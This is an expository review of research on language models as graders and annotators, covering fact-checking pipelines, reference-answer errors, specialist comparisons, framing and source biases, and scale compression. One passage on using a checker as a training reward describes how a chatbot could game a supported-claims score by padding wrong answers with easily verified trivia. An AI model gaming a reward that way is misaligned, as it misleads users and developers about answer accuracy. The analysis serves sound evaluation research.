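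A model first split each sentence of an answer into single claims, then replaced pronouns with names and restored any missing dates or conditions, so that someone could check each claim without the rest of the answer. A second model turned each claim into a search query. The researchers kept only results from 1,397 approved web domains, mostly those of public bodies, news organisations and companies, and excluded two fact-checking sites so that nobody could copy a verdict.

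Three professional annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence as of a stated date. The date matters because the right answer to 46% of the questions could change over time. When the annotators disagreed, the researchers didn't always follow the majority. If two annotators found too little evidence and the third found a passage that refuted the claim, the label was "refuted". This is reasonable for a factual claim, because the other two may just have missed the passage, but it would make no sense for a preference label, where one person's opinion can't overrule two others'.

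False claims made up 21% of those the annotators could settle. Niwa and colleagues tested six models as checkers, and all did worse on claims that directly answered the question than on supplementary ones. For example, one chatbot was asked whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free and falsely answered that it normally costs money. That claim matters much more than an accurate aside about which number to call, but a simple average counts them equally. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question, so the average mostly reflects the easier, supplementary ones.

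Evidence also affected these scores, which fell when the checkers had to find the relevant passage in longer documents or several sources. The gap between the best and worst models tripled when they had to choose the source themselves. A developer who compares checkers only on short, preselected passages could therefore easily conclude that a cheap one is good enough.

#### Using a checker as a training signal

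Human checking cost about $7.50 per claim in this study. Answers averaged 11 claims, so checking one cost roughly $85, which is far too expensive for training a chatbot on many thousands of answers. An automated checker could instead serve as a reward model, scoring each answer during training. The simplest score is the share of claims that the checker labels as supported.

This score is easy to exploit. A chatbot that wrongly says calling an ambulance costs money, then adds nine true facts about Japanese hospitals, scores 90%. Another chatbot that correctly says the call is free, then adds one true detail for which the checker finds no evidence, scores 50%. Training on this score would reward chatbots for adding easily verified trivia to wrong answers. The developer could give more weight to the claim that answers the question, but Niwa and colleagues found that checkers were least accurate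 on those claims.

Outdated evidence would do a different kind of harm. If a checker behaved as Luna did in the PayPal example, it would reward a chatbot for naming the former chief executive and might penalise it for naming the current one. Running the checker again wouldn't reliably fix this, since it could find the same old article each time. The developer would need to make the checker open its sources and check their dates. The developer would also need to compare its labels on a random sample of claims with those of people who have done the same.

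## Grading answers that require specialist knowledge

A model needs a source to check a politician's claim and the correct solution to mark a finance exam. Sometimes it can't work out that solution. Models grade answers badly when they would get the question wrong themselves, unless someone gives them a correct reference answer. Specialists usually write these references, but they make mistakes too. In one recent set of physics problems, the specialists' solutions contained more errors than the best model's answers.

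### Questions the judge gets wrong

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had six models answer 200 questions with definite answers. Forty were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. The other 160 were new questions on business and finance, such as how a two-year lease on telephones should appear in a company's accounts, and each took about an hour to write. Three analysts with finance degrees marked every answer against the correct solution, and any mistake made an answer incorrect. The researchers dropped the 13% of cases in which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

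Five of the models then acted as judges. In one task, they saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to choose the more correct one. They did this with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, and with a solution written by a person. The table shows Cohen's kappa between each judge and the analysts, split by whether the judge had answered the question correctly itself:

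| Judge | No reference: judge right / wrong | Own answer: judge right / wrong | Human solution: judge right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 / 0.30 | 0.86 / 0.16 | 0.92 / 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 / 0.39 | 0.86 / 0.35 | 0.93 / 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 / −0.08 | 0.88 / −0.08 | 0.91 / 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.14 | 0.78 / 0.63 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 / 0.13 | 0.53 / 0.02 | 0.77 / 0.56 |

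Guessing would be right half the time on these pairs, so a kappa of 0.78 means about 89% correct choices and a kappa of 0.30 means about 65%. GPT-4o could sometimes recognise the right answer to a question it had got wrong, but not often enough to be much use. Its accuracy fell to about 58% when it was given its own wrong answer and rose to about 92% when it was given a correct solution.

Giving the judges the human solution removed most of the gap, so the main cause was that they lacked the answer, though difficult questions might also be harder for anyone to grade. This condition mostly tests whether a judge can compare an answer with a key, much as the PolitiFact summaries tested whether models could copy a verdict. The analysts also had the solution, so the experiment doesn't show how well they would have graded without it.

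An overall agreement rate can hide the problem. Suppose a judge answers 90% of a test's questions correctly and grades as GPT-4o did without a reference, choosing correctly on 89% of pairs when it answered the question correctly and 65% when it didn't. It will choose correctly on 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 65% = 87% of pairs overall, but it will be unreliable on the hardest tenth of the questions, which a developer needs to tell the strongest models apart. The same difficulty limits how many human labels a judge can save when it is no better than the system it judges.

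#### What makes a good reference

MT-Bench supplied reference answers, written by GPT-4, for its maths and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 answers were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 and concluded that its corners lay on a straight line, but the area is 3.

Who wrote the reference mattered little as long as it was correct. GPT-4o solutions that people had checked worked almost as well as human ones, so a developer can save time by having specialists check solutions instead of writing them. A wrong reference led judges to reject correct answers, and a slightly wrong one could do more harm than an unrelated text. Judges occasionally identified the mistake and disregarded the reference, but more often they reasoned badly. Krumdick and colleagues also found that Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with people better when given human solutions than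 GPT-4o did when given its own. A developer with a limited budget should probably pay for accurate references before a stronger judge.

A detailed marking scheme may serve the same purpose. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, open models graded 631 answers by German economics and medical students on 103 criteria. Replacing one human rater with the best combination of model and prompt maintained or raised alpha on 91 criteria, and models passed the alt-test on 90. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations on 15 models, and the best result from so many attempts will be partly due to luck. The students had to research a question online and argue for an answer, so the criteria may test reasoning more than knowledge of medicine or economics.

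### Comparisons with health specialists

Many professional questions have no short solution to put in the prompt. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, asked ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists to compare answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo to 25 questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, as did ten lay people per field:

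| Field | Specialists with each other | GPT-4 with specialists | GPT-4 in the role of a specialist, with specialists | GPT-4 with lay people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dietetics | 75% | 64% | 68% | 80% |
| Mental health | 72% | 60% | 64% | 80% |

GPT-4 agreed with the specialists less than they agreed with each other, and it agreed most with people who had no training. The specialists' comments suggest two reasons. GPT-4 tended to miss dangers like the one a psychologist saw in an answer that told the user what condition they probably had, based on a couple of vague symptoms. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the psychologists worried that too much information could overwhelm a patient.

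The sample is very small, though. All of GPT-4's percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that Szymanski and colleagues compared it with one combined verdict for each of the 25 questions. If so, telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist changed the result on one question in each field, and GPT-4 matched lay people on 20 questions and dietitians on 16. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, although the paper reports a p-value below 0.0001.

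Using a combined verdict would also understate how far GPT-4 falls short of the specialists, because specialists agree with their majority more often than with one another. A typical dietitian would match the majority roughly 85% of the time, so GPT-4's 64% would be 21 points lower, not 11.

#### Physicians in HealthBench

A much larger comparison gives a better result for the model. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical answers, includes 60,896 yes-or-no grades from physicians on whether an answer meets a written criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians within the same range. GPT-4.1's macro F1 was 0.709. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI summaries on medical questions, repeated the check on 3,000 of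 the cases and got 0.707.

GPT-4.1 may be about as good as another physician at this task, but that is a fairly low standard, because physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases. They marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two physicians grading at random at that rate would agree on 0.77² + 0.23² = 65% of cases. Their agreement of about 78% therefore gives a kappa of only about 0.37. When two physicians disagree, a grader can match only one of them, so even a perfect grader would match about 89% of the physicians' grades.

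Using better physicians as graders might not improve agreement much, since Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in strictness between physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in grades. The odds of disagreement were about 2.5 times as high when a question was ambiguous or left out context as when it had no uncertainty. Real medical uncertainty made no difference. Adding the patient's age or medication to a question could therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of it.

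The paper attributes much of the rest to how individual physicians respond to individual cases, citing the 81.8% of variation in grades that neither the physician nor the criterion explains. That figure overstates disagreement. The statistical model has no separate term for the case, so it also includes real differences between good and bad answers in the 81.8%.

A physician-level standard can also be too easy to meet. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compared an automated grader with three senior physicians on 159 answers. The researchers scored each physician against the other two, with a fourth settling disagreements. They would accept the grader if its macro F1 was at least the lower quartile of the physicians' scores, or if its 95% confidence interval included their average. With only three physicians, a grader can meet the first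 criterion while scoring below two of them. The second wrongly treats a non-significant difference as equivalence, and it gets easier to meet as the sample shrinks, because the interval widens.

### Law and security

Lawyers' grades depend heavily on how researchers ask for them. Snorkel AI's *JudgmentBench* (2026), a joint project with Stanford Law School and the legal AI company Harvey, used 30 tasks from legal practice. The researchers produced AI answers at three intended levels of quality. Practising lawyers scored answers against a rubric, a list of criteria fixed in advance, and chose the better of two answers. They gave about 1,500 judgements of each kind.

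The pairwise choices recovered the intended order with an average rank correlation of 0.908, compared with 0.150 for the rubric scores. The 95% interval for the difference is 0.49 to 1.02. With three answers, a perfect order has a correlation of 1, swapping two neighbours gives 0.5, and random orders average 0. An average of 0.908 could therefore mean a perfect order about four times in five and one swap in the rest, while 0.150 is not far above chance. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring, and model graders showed the same pattern.

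This result matters to anyone who trains or tests models with rubrics, as HealthBench does. But the researchers created the answers and decided which were better. If they weakened an answer in ways the rubric didn't cover, the lawyers could see the difference when comparing answers side by side but still give both the same rubric score. In that case, a better rubric might close much of the gap. Pairwise choices also can't show whether the better of two contracts is good enough to sign, so a law firm would still need an absolute standard.

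*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested model grading of legal work on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and the models' grades differed substantially from those of the human examiners. GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik-11B, a Polish model, scored only 70 to 74 points on the exam's multiple-choice test, where the examiners expected more than 90%. Models with scores this low would often be grading without having the right answer, though weak legal knowledge may not be the only reason the grades differed.

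#### Comments on vulnerable code

Camporese, Massacci and Gong (2026), in *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments*, tested whether four leading models could replace human annotators on technical text. The text came from people who had examined code with security flaws and explained what they thought was wrong. Four annotators labelled 263 of these comments, and the models were tested as replacements for each annotator in turn on nine yes-or-no labels, such as whether a comment mentioned a possible attack. The researchers used unpublished data so that the models couldn't have seen the labels in training.

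The models were more than 75% accurate, but most labels apply to few comments, which makes it easy to be right by chance. Correcting for this cut the figure by about half. Descriptions of the labels helped unevenly, and the models still weren't reliable enough to replace a person, even though they had access to the other annotators' labels. In the final round, the researchers also helped the models by removing the comments that people had disagreed about and using them as examples.

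It isn't clear that the models lacked security knowledge. For some labels, the annotator only has to decide whether a comment mentions a line number or a variable name. The codebook's example of a comment that mentions a line number begins "In this line" and contains no number. A security expert who hadn't discussed the labels with the team might well decide that it doesn't mention one. The result is good evidence against using these models with this codebook, but weaker evidence that security is too specialised for them.

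### Errors in the experts' answers

Experts can be wrong even about questions with a definite answer. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A leading expert would typically need up to a day to solve each one. The researchers didn't want a model judge to add errors, so they rewrote the problems to have numerical answers that are hard to guess and easy to check.

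OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first appeared to have made mistakes on several problems, but a check with the specialists who had contributed those problems found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, Astra's answer to each of those problems was right. Its final score with web access was 49 out of 50.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem in six established physics tests. Physicists re-examined answers marked wrong to find the cause. In the three tests based on published exercises, they blamed the model in only 4 of 152 cases. The others came from wrong reference solutions, badly posed questions or faulty grading. One automatic grader gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the answer key had the equivalent √6P/18.

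Correcting these faults raised the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, dramatically:

| Test | Before | After | Questions before | Questions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 47.3% | 78.7% | 202 | 116 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 61.0% | 87.2% | 50 | 49 |
| CritPt | 32.3% | 87.5% | 70 | 54 |

The three increases aren't equally convincing. On HLE-Physics, the model got the equivalent of about 96 questions right before the correction (47.3% of 202) and 91 afterwards (78.7% of 116). The score rose because the researchers removed 86 questions, so the increase is convincing only if they were right to remove them. On CMT-Benchmark, they repaired 29 questions and dropped only one, and the number of correct answers rose from about 31 to 43. This is much better evidence that the model's original score was too low.

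The physicists didn't have the official solutions to CritPt, so they worked out their own. Graded against these, the model scored 82.6% on 56 problems with the questions unchanged. Most of the original gap therefore came from the official solutions or the grading, but the researchers couldn't tell which without seeing those solutions.

#### One-sided corrections

For four of the six tests, including HLE-Physics, the physicists re-examined only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. This kind of audit can find correct answers that a grader rejected, but it misses wrong answers that a grader accepted and flawed questions on which the model happened to give the expected answer.

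When the answer is a long number, a model is unlikely to make exactly the same mistake as the answer key, but with yes-or-no labels, any two wrong answers match. If a hospital rechecked only the cases where a model disagreed with its physicians, it would miss every case where both had made the same mistake. It should also recheck a random sample of the cases where they agreed.

### When the model knows more than the experts

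As models improve, errors in the key account for a growing share of their apparent mistakes. Suppose that 5% of the reference answers are wrong, that a wrong reference rejects every correct answer, and that a model's wrong answers never match the key. If a is the model's true accuracy and e is the share of wrong references, the measured score is a(1 − e), and the share of apparent mistakes that are really the key's fault is:

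ae / (1 − a(1 − e))

| True accuracy | Measured score | Apparent mistakes caused by the key |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 5% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 71% |

No model can reliably score above 95% on this test without reproducing some of the answer key's errors, so the key is adequate for grading a weak model but nearly useless for studying a strong model's mistakes.

With yes-or-no labels, the effect of expert mistakes on agreement depends on whether the experts make the same ones. Suppose each expert is right 90% of the time and a model is right 98% of the time, with mistakes unrelated to theirs. The model agrees with an expert on 0.98 × 0.90 + 0.02 × 0.10 = 88% of items. If the experts' mistakes are also unrelated to each other, two experts agree on 82%, and the model correctly looks better than a human rater. But if the experts all learned the same outdated rule and make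 identical mistakes, they agree with each other on 100% of items. The model still agrees with them on only 88%, so it wrongly looks worse than the experts.

High agreement among experts is therefore reassuring only if we have another reason to think they are right. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that model judges trained on human evaluations inherit the evaluators' biases, so a developer who selects judges only by their agreement with experts could reject a more accurate judge.

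Physicists can settle a disagreement by redoing the calculation, preferably without knowing which answer came from the model, but physicians and lawyers often have no equivalent check. If three physicians fault an answer for not sending the patient to hospital and the model doesn't, a second panel may only repeat the first panel's opinion. Clinical trials or the outcomes of similar patients might provide better evidence. Without such evidence, agreement with specialists can show that a model grades as they do, but not that it grades better.

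## Experiments on framing and source cues

People and models that rate political claims usually see the speaker's name. He et al. suggested that GPT-4o mini may have struggled with political claims partly because it lacked awareness of political framing. But researchers have also run experiments in which they changed a text's stated author, reworded the question or made the text sound more or less confident. The results suggest that models are, if anything, too sensitive to such cues.

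### Party names on immigration statements

The most direct comparison of people and models uses labels of political stance, not truthfulness. In *LLMs as annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025) reused 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. In an earlier experiment, Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer had removed the original party names from these statements and randomly added one of four party names or none. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" could therefore be attributed to the Greens or to the far-right Freedom Party. Ten people then labelled each statement as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave every version to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and two Llama models.

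People rated statements more positively under the Greens' name and more negatively under the Freedom Party's, but the names of the two centrist parties made no significant difference. The models' ratings shifted in the same directions, and the centrist parties' names affected them too. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimates that the Greens' name raised the probability of a "positive" label by 22 percentage points for people and 46 for models. These estimates come from a regression that accounts for differences between statements, so they describe a fairly typical statement. Without that adjustment, the effect on the models was 14 points, probably because many statements are too clear for a party name to change the label.

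The models' changes were also more one-sided than people's. With the Social Democrats' name shown, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. People changed about as many neutral labels to positive as to negative, which looks more like ordinary inconsistency.

Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. But on another 200 statements, mostly about less divisive subjects, the party shown made no systematic difference. The models seem to rely on what they have learned about each party's positions.

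That knowledge can be useful, since a party's name helps a reader guess whether "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" is friendly or hostile. But if a researcher uses such labels to measure how parties differ, the results will partly reflect the model's prior associations with each party.

### The same opinion from different authors

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models write 4,800 opinion statements on 24 topics, such as lockdowns and Taiwan's sovereignty. The same models then rated their agreement with each statement from 0% to 100%, once with no author named and nine times with an author named, such as "a person", "a person from China" or another AI model.

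When no author was given, average agreement was above 90%. On international politics, attributing the statements to a person from China lowered agreement by 24 points for DeepSeek Reasoner, 14 for Grok 2 and 3 for OpenAI's o3-mini. Mistral's 5-point drop wasn't statistically significant.

In one example, DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". Its stated reason was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China Principle. Similarly, Grok 2's rating of a statement in favour of universal public healthcare fell from 95% to 0% when the author was described as American. The models apparently judged whether the author was likely to hold the opinion rather than the opinion itself.

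Germani and Spitale call the main pattern an anti-Chinese bias, but they think it comes from expectations about national opinion rather than hostility. The results for other topics support this explanation. Chinese authorship had no visible effect on environmental topics, and it slightly raised DeepSeek's agreement with statements about the war in Gaza.

Loi (2026), in *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, describes a preregistered test on newer models, which rated the strength of arguments from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol gave these average scores to two arguments about US AI policy:

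| Argument | From CODEPINK, an antiwar group | From College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

If Sol simply trusted CODEPINK less, the gap between the columns would be the same in both rows. Loi therefore subtracts one gap from the other:

(0.359 − 0.639) − (0.742 − 0.721) = −0.301

A fixed preference for one source would give a difference of zero. The large difference suggests that Sol's score depended on whether the argument fitted the organisation, although CODEPINK and College Republicans also differ in other ways, such as how well known they are. The test had no version without a source, so the difference could come from Sol marking CODEPINK down or College Republicans up. GPT-4o's corresponding differences were below 0.05 on every pair of sources tested.

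In a statement from the University of Zurich, Spitale concludes that language models should be "useful assistants, but never judges". The experiment doesn't support a conclusion that strong, because a researcher can often avoid the problem by not telling the model who wrote the text.

#### The missing test on factual claims

None of these ratings has a correct answer, so when a rating changes, we can't tell which version was wrong. *Veracity Bias and Beyond* (2025) describes a stricter design, in which models judge the correctness of identical solutions attributed to people from different demographic groups. If the verdict changes with the attribution, at least one verdict is wrong, because the author's identity doesn't affect whether a solution is correct.

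The equivalent experiment for political claims would show a model the same PolitiFact statement under a Democrat's name, a Republican's name and no name. DeVerna and colleagues named the speaker in their fact-checking prompts but didn't vary the name, so their scores can't show whether naming the speaker helped or misled the models.

### Leading questions

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) turned 756 cases from law, medicine, finance and simulated robotics into about 55,000 questions for *Framing QA*, varying the question while keeping the facts of each case the same. In one legal case, a customer wants to sue a national chain whose local branch has closed and asks whom to file the claim against. The right category is "courts", but a leading question might be worded "Is this a consumer question?" or mention the customer's dissatisfaction with the shop.

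Nine open models answered 55% to 62% of neutral multiple-choice questions correctly. When the wording favoured the right option, they scored 70% to 90%, and when it favoured a wrong one, 48% to 62%. These averages hide the strongest effect, which came from naming an option in the question itself:

| Model | Question names the right option | Question names a wrong option | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
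| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 34% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67% | 61% | 6 |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 28% | 60 |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 55% | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90% | 29% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 82% | 48% | 34 |

The small models mostly agreed with whatever answer the question suggested, so they looked very accurate when that answer was right. The larger model in each family was less affected by the suggestion.

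Adding a misleading premise without a leading question did not seem to lower accuracy, which was 67% to 85%. It is a little suspicious that this is higher than on neutral questions. In the paper's example, the question with the misleading premise still names the correct category, so it may reveal the answer.

On yes-or-no questions, no model answered every version of any case correctly. This is a hard standard to meet, because each case had about 63 versions. A model that was right 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 63 right in 0.9⁶³ ≈ 0.1% of cases. Some versions are also confusing. The expected answer to "This is not a courts question, correct?" is "No" if it is a courts question, but a person might say "No" to mean that it isn't one.

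Average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions was only 52% to 61%. The errors were concentrated in particular cases, so a researcher can't assume that rewording a question several times will give independent errors that average out.

In the robotics test, GPT-4.1 mini controlled a simulated household robot. It completed 55% of the task on average when the instructions were slanted in the right direction and 52% when they were slanted in the wrong direction, a much smaller effect than on the text questions. For the text questions, Kim and colleagues tested only open models and asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, so stronger models may do better. They also didn't give the variants to people, who can be misled by leading questions too.

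Wrong suggestions also affected models in simulated medical consultations. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, a patient's mistaken self-diagnosis lowered diagnostic accuracy by 7 to 9 points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and by 39 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was wrong, it gave the patient's diagnosis 81% of the time, against 33% expected by chance. For annotation, listing the possible labels is therefore safer than asking "Is this claim false?", which suggests an answer.

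### Confident writing

The factual error rates in Hosking and colleagues' experiment show how tone can hide mistakes from crowd workers:

| Instruction to the model | Marked wrong by crowd workers | Marked wrong by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers marked the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. The workers had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but a confident tone may have made this seem unnecessary.

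The researchers' percentages correspond to errors in only 6 of 48 cautious answers, 12 of 59 ordinary ones and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the difference between ordinary and assertive answers could easily be due to chance. Content also varied with tone, as cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims. That should have led the workers to mark fewer errors in the cautious answers, but they marked more.

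Hosking and colleagues didn't test model raters for this bias, but a model could acquire it by training on crowd preferences. They found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with human feedback, sounded more assertive than other models of the same rated quality. They treat this as preliminary evidence because the models' training also differed in other ways.

### Crowd workers' politics

Crowd workers tend to think political claims are truer than they are. Soprano converted workers' judgements and expert verdicts to a scale of −1 for false, 0 for in-between and +1 for true. In an exploratory study, workers' ratings were on average 0.32 higher than the experts', and Republicans and very conservative workers overrated claims the most.

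Soprano then preregistered a new experiment with 302 US workers. The workers again rated claims as truer than they were, by 0.33, but the differences between political groups didn't reappear. Soprano also found no significant evidence that workers favoured claims from their own side, though this doesn't prove that they were impartial. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people were particularly susceptible to misinformation that supported their political views.

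Workers overrated claims more when they liked the speaker, with a correlation of 0.25. Soprano calls this the affect heuristic, meaning that people judge by their feelings instead of the evidence. Workers may also come to like a speaker whose claim seems true, which could also explain the correlation. Randomly changing the speaker's name would separate these explanations.

Confident workers made larger errors on average. Workers with a stronger belief in science also did, although Soprano had predicted the opposite. The thesis also lists 39 cognitive biases that could affect fact-checking, such as relying too heavily on the first source found. Most of these are plausible risks that the experiment didn't test.

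### Ten people or one model ten times

Averaging removes biases that point in different directions, but not those that everyone shares. Suppose ten people rate a Democrat's claim and a Republican's claim from 0 to 100, and the correct rating for both is 50. Everyone overrates truth by 5 points. Five of the raters are Democrats and five are Republicans, and each adds 10 points for their own side and subtracts 10 for the other. A model doesn't overrate truth in general, but favours Democrats by the same 10 points:

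| Rater | Democrat's claim | Republican's claim | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each Democratic rater | 65 | 45 | 20 |
| Each Republican rater | 45 | 65 | −20 |
| Average of all ten people | 55 | 55 | 0 |
| Model, run ten times and averaged | 60 | 40 | 20 |

The human average is still 5 points too high, but it is the same for both parties, as it should be. The model's ratings are as biased as a single Democratic rater's, and running it again does not reduce this bias. Over thousands of claims, its labels would create a false difference in honesty between the parties.

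The human annotators' advantage depends on their political balance. A group of eight Democrats and two Republicans would produce averages of 61 and 49, a false difference of 12 points. In Soprano's second experiment, 53% of the workers were Democrats and 27% were Republicans, so a real crowd can easily be unbalanced.

More generally, if each rater's error has variance σ² and the errors of any two raters have correlation ρ, then the average of n raters has an error variance of:

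σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

A group of n raters whose errors have a correlation of ρ is worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent raters. If ten people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, they are worth about 3.6 independent raters. If the errors of ten runs of a model have a correlation of 0.95, the runs are worth just over one.

Repeating a prompt may do little to reduce bias from source cues, since the Llama models in Vallejo Vera and Driggers' experiment gave almost identical labels over ten runs of the same prompt. Combining different models may not help much either, because all four models rated statements more positively when they were attributed to the Greens and more negatively when they were attributed to the Freedom Party.

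A bias that a model repeats is easier to find and correct. A researcher can show the model each claim with and without the speaker's party and measure the difference on every item. People remember a claim after reading it once, so to run the same test on human raters, the researcher has to use different people for each version.

### Which framing awareness a substitute needs

Like a good fact-checker, a model needs to notice when an accurate statement gives a false impression. It should also recognise when framing makes no difference. In Soprano's example, saying that 60% of people survived a disaster states the same fact as saying that 40% did not, so both versions deserve the same truthfulness label.

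A model that replaces human annotators shouldn't copy the error of rating a claim higher because the speaker is likeable or belongs to a favoured party. But if most workers make this error, a model can score higher on an agreement test by making it too.

However, the speaker's identity is sometimes legitimate evidence. Loi argues that when nobody can check a claim directly, it matters who makes it and what they stand to lose by making it. A conservative think tank that argues for a carbon tax may deserve extra attention because this goes against its usual position. But it might also have a hidden interest, so the surprising position alone isn't enough reason to trust the claim.

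Models don't seem to apply this reasoning consistently. In an exploratory test by Loi, Claude Sonnet 4 responded differently to two arguments that were unexpected from their stated sources. It raised its score from 0.65 to 0.75 for an argument to reform Germany's limit on public debt when the stated source was Christian Lindner, a fiscal conservative. It lowered its score from 0.65 to 0.58 for a defence of the limit when the stated source was a foundation close to the Social Democrats, and questioned whether that attribution was authentic. The model saw the different sources within one conversation, so earlier ratings may have influenced later ones.

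Loi recommends judging an argument's strength separately from whether the source would really have made it and how credible the source is. For fact-checking, a model may need the speaker's name to find the right evidence, since a claim such as "I voted against the bill" can't be checked without it. A second run could then compare the claim with the voting record without seeing the speaker's party.

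On Austrian immigration policy, models relied on party names more than people did, so the experiments don't support the idea that models fail because they overlook political cues. None of these experiments tested whether models can recognise a misleading but accurate claim.

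## How models spread labels across a scale

A rater who can't tell whether a claim is true can limit the size of her mistake by calling it "mixed". Suppose 40% of people label a claim false, 20% mixed and 40% true, and a researcher counts these labels as 0, 1 and 2. Three ways of guessing a randomly chosen person's label give these results:

| Guess | Matches the person's label | Average distance from it |
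|---|---|---|
| Always "mixed" | 20% | 0.80 |
| Always "false" | 40% | 1.00 |
| At random, in the proportions 40/20/40 | 36% | 0.96 |

The label "mixed" is never more than one step from any human label, so it has the lowest average distance from them, but it also matches the fewest of them exactly. A developer who compares models by average distance will therefore favour a model that always answers "mixed". Only the random guesses reproduce the spread of human labels, and making them requires no knowledge of the claim.

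Central-category bias means using the middle of a scale more often than people do, as GPT-4o mini did on the PolitiFact claims. Ratings can also be too high on average (leniency) or too low (severity). A manager who gives nearly everyone 3 or 4 out of 5 is lenient and also overuses the middle of the scale.

Average distance can also mislead on real data. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), 12 graduate students and six models scored the same items from 0 to 5. The gap between the models' average score and the students' was typically no more than 9% of the scale on chatbot answers from MT-Bench, compared with 13% on statements rated for toxicity. But the intraclass correlation, which also accounts for how much the items differ from one another, was only 0.52 for the chatbot answers, against 0.86 for the toxicity ratings. The models' scores were closer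 to the students' on the chatbot answers, but the models were worse at telling good answers from bad than at telling toxic statements from harmless ones.

### Clustering in the middle

The most striking figure for central-category bias comes from political news. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) asked five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, to rate news sentences on 16 versions of a left-to-right political scale. Depending on the version, the models put 44% to 67% of the sentences in the middle third of the scale, while 19% of the human labels fell there.

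However, those human labels describe the outlet that published the sentence, not the sentence. A left-leaning newspaper also prints sentences with no political content, and "neutral" is the right label for them. The prompt also told the models to use the midpoint when the evidence was absent, mixed or unclear. The models may well have been right more often than the 19% suggests.

When rating the sentiment of film reviews, the same models used the middle of the scale slightly less than people did. They put 8% to 27% of the reviews there, and their scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 to 0.95 with people's ratings. Models evidently don't avoid the ends of a scale when a text expresses a clear opinion.

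#### Clock drawings

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* (Zhang, Elluri and colleagues, 2026) studied a test for cognitive impairment in which patients draw a clock showing ten past eleven. Drawings are scored from 0 (unrecognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate). The researchers used 597 drawings, about 100 at each score. GPT-5 gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that should have scored 0, and a 4 to 60 of the 100 that should have scored 5.

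Zhang and colleagues argue that GPT-5 could distinguish the drawings but tended to avoid extreme scores. Their figures support this at the bottom of the scale, where GPT-5 correctly scored 35% of the drawings that deserved a 0 and scored only two that deserved a 1 as 0. It could apparently tell the two groups apart, but its standard for a 0 was too strict. At the top, it gave 22 drawings that deserved a 5 and 26 that deserved a 4 the same score of 5, so it probably couldn't tell those groups apart.

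Any error on a drawing whose correct score is 0 or 5 moves the score towards the centre of the scale, so ordinary mistakes also pull scores inwards. To allow for this, Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-5 with an image model they had trained on this kind of drawing. GPT-5 erred towards the centre on 34% of drawings and the image model on 26%. This is good evidence that GPT-5 compresses the scale more, although the image model also made smaller errors overall.

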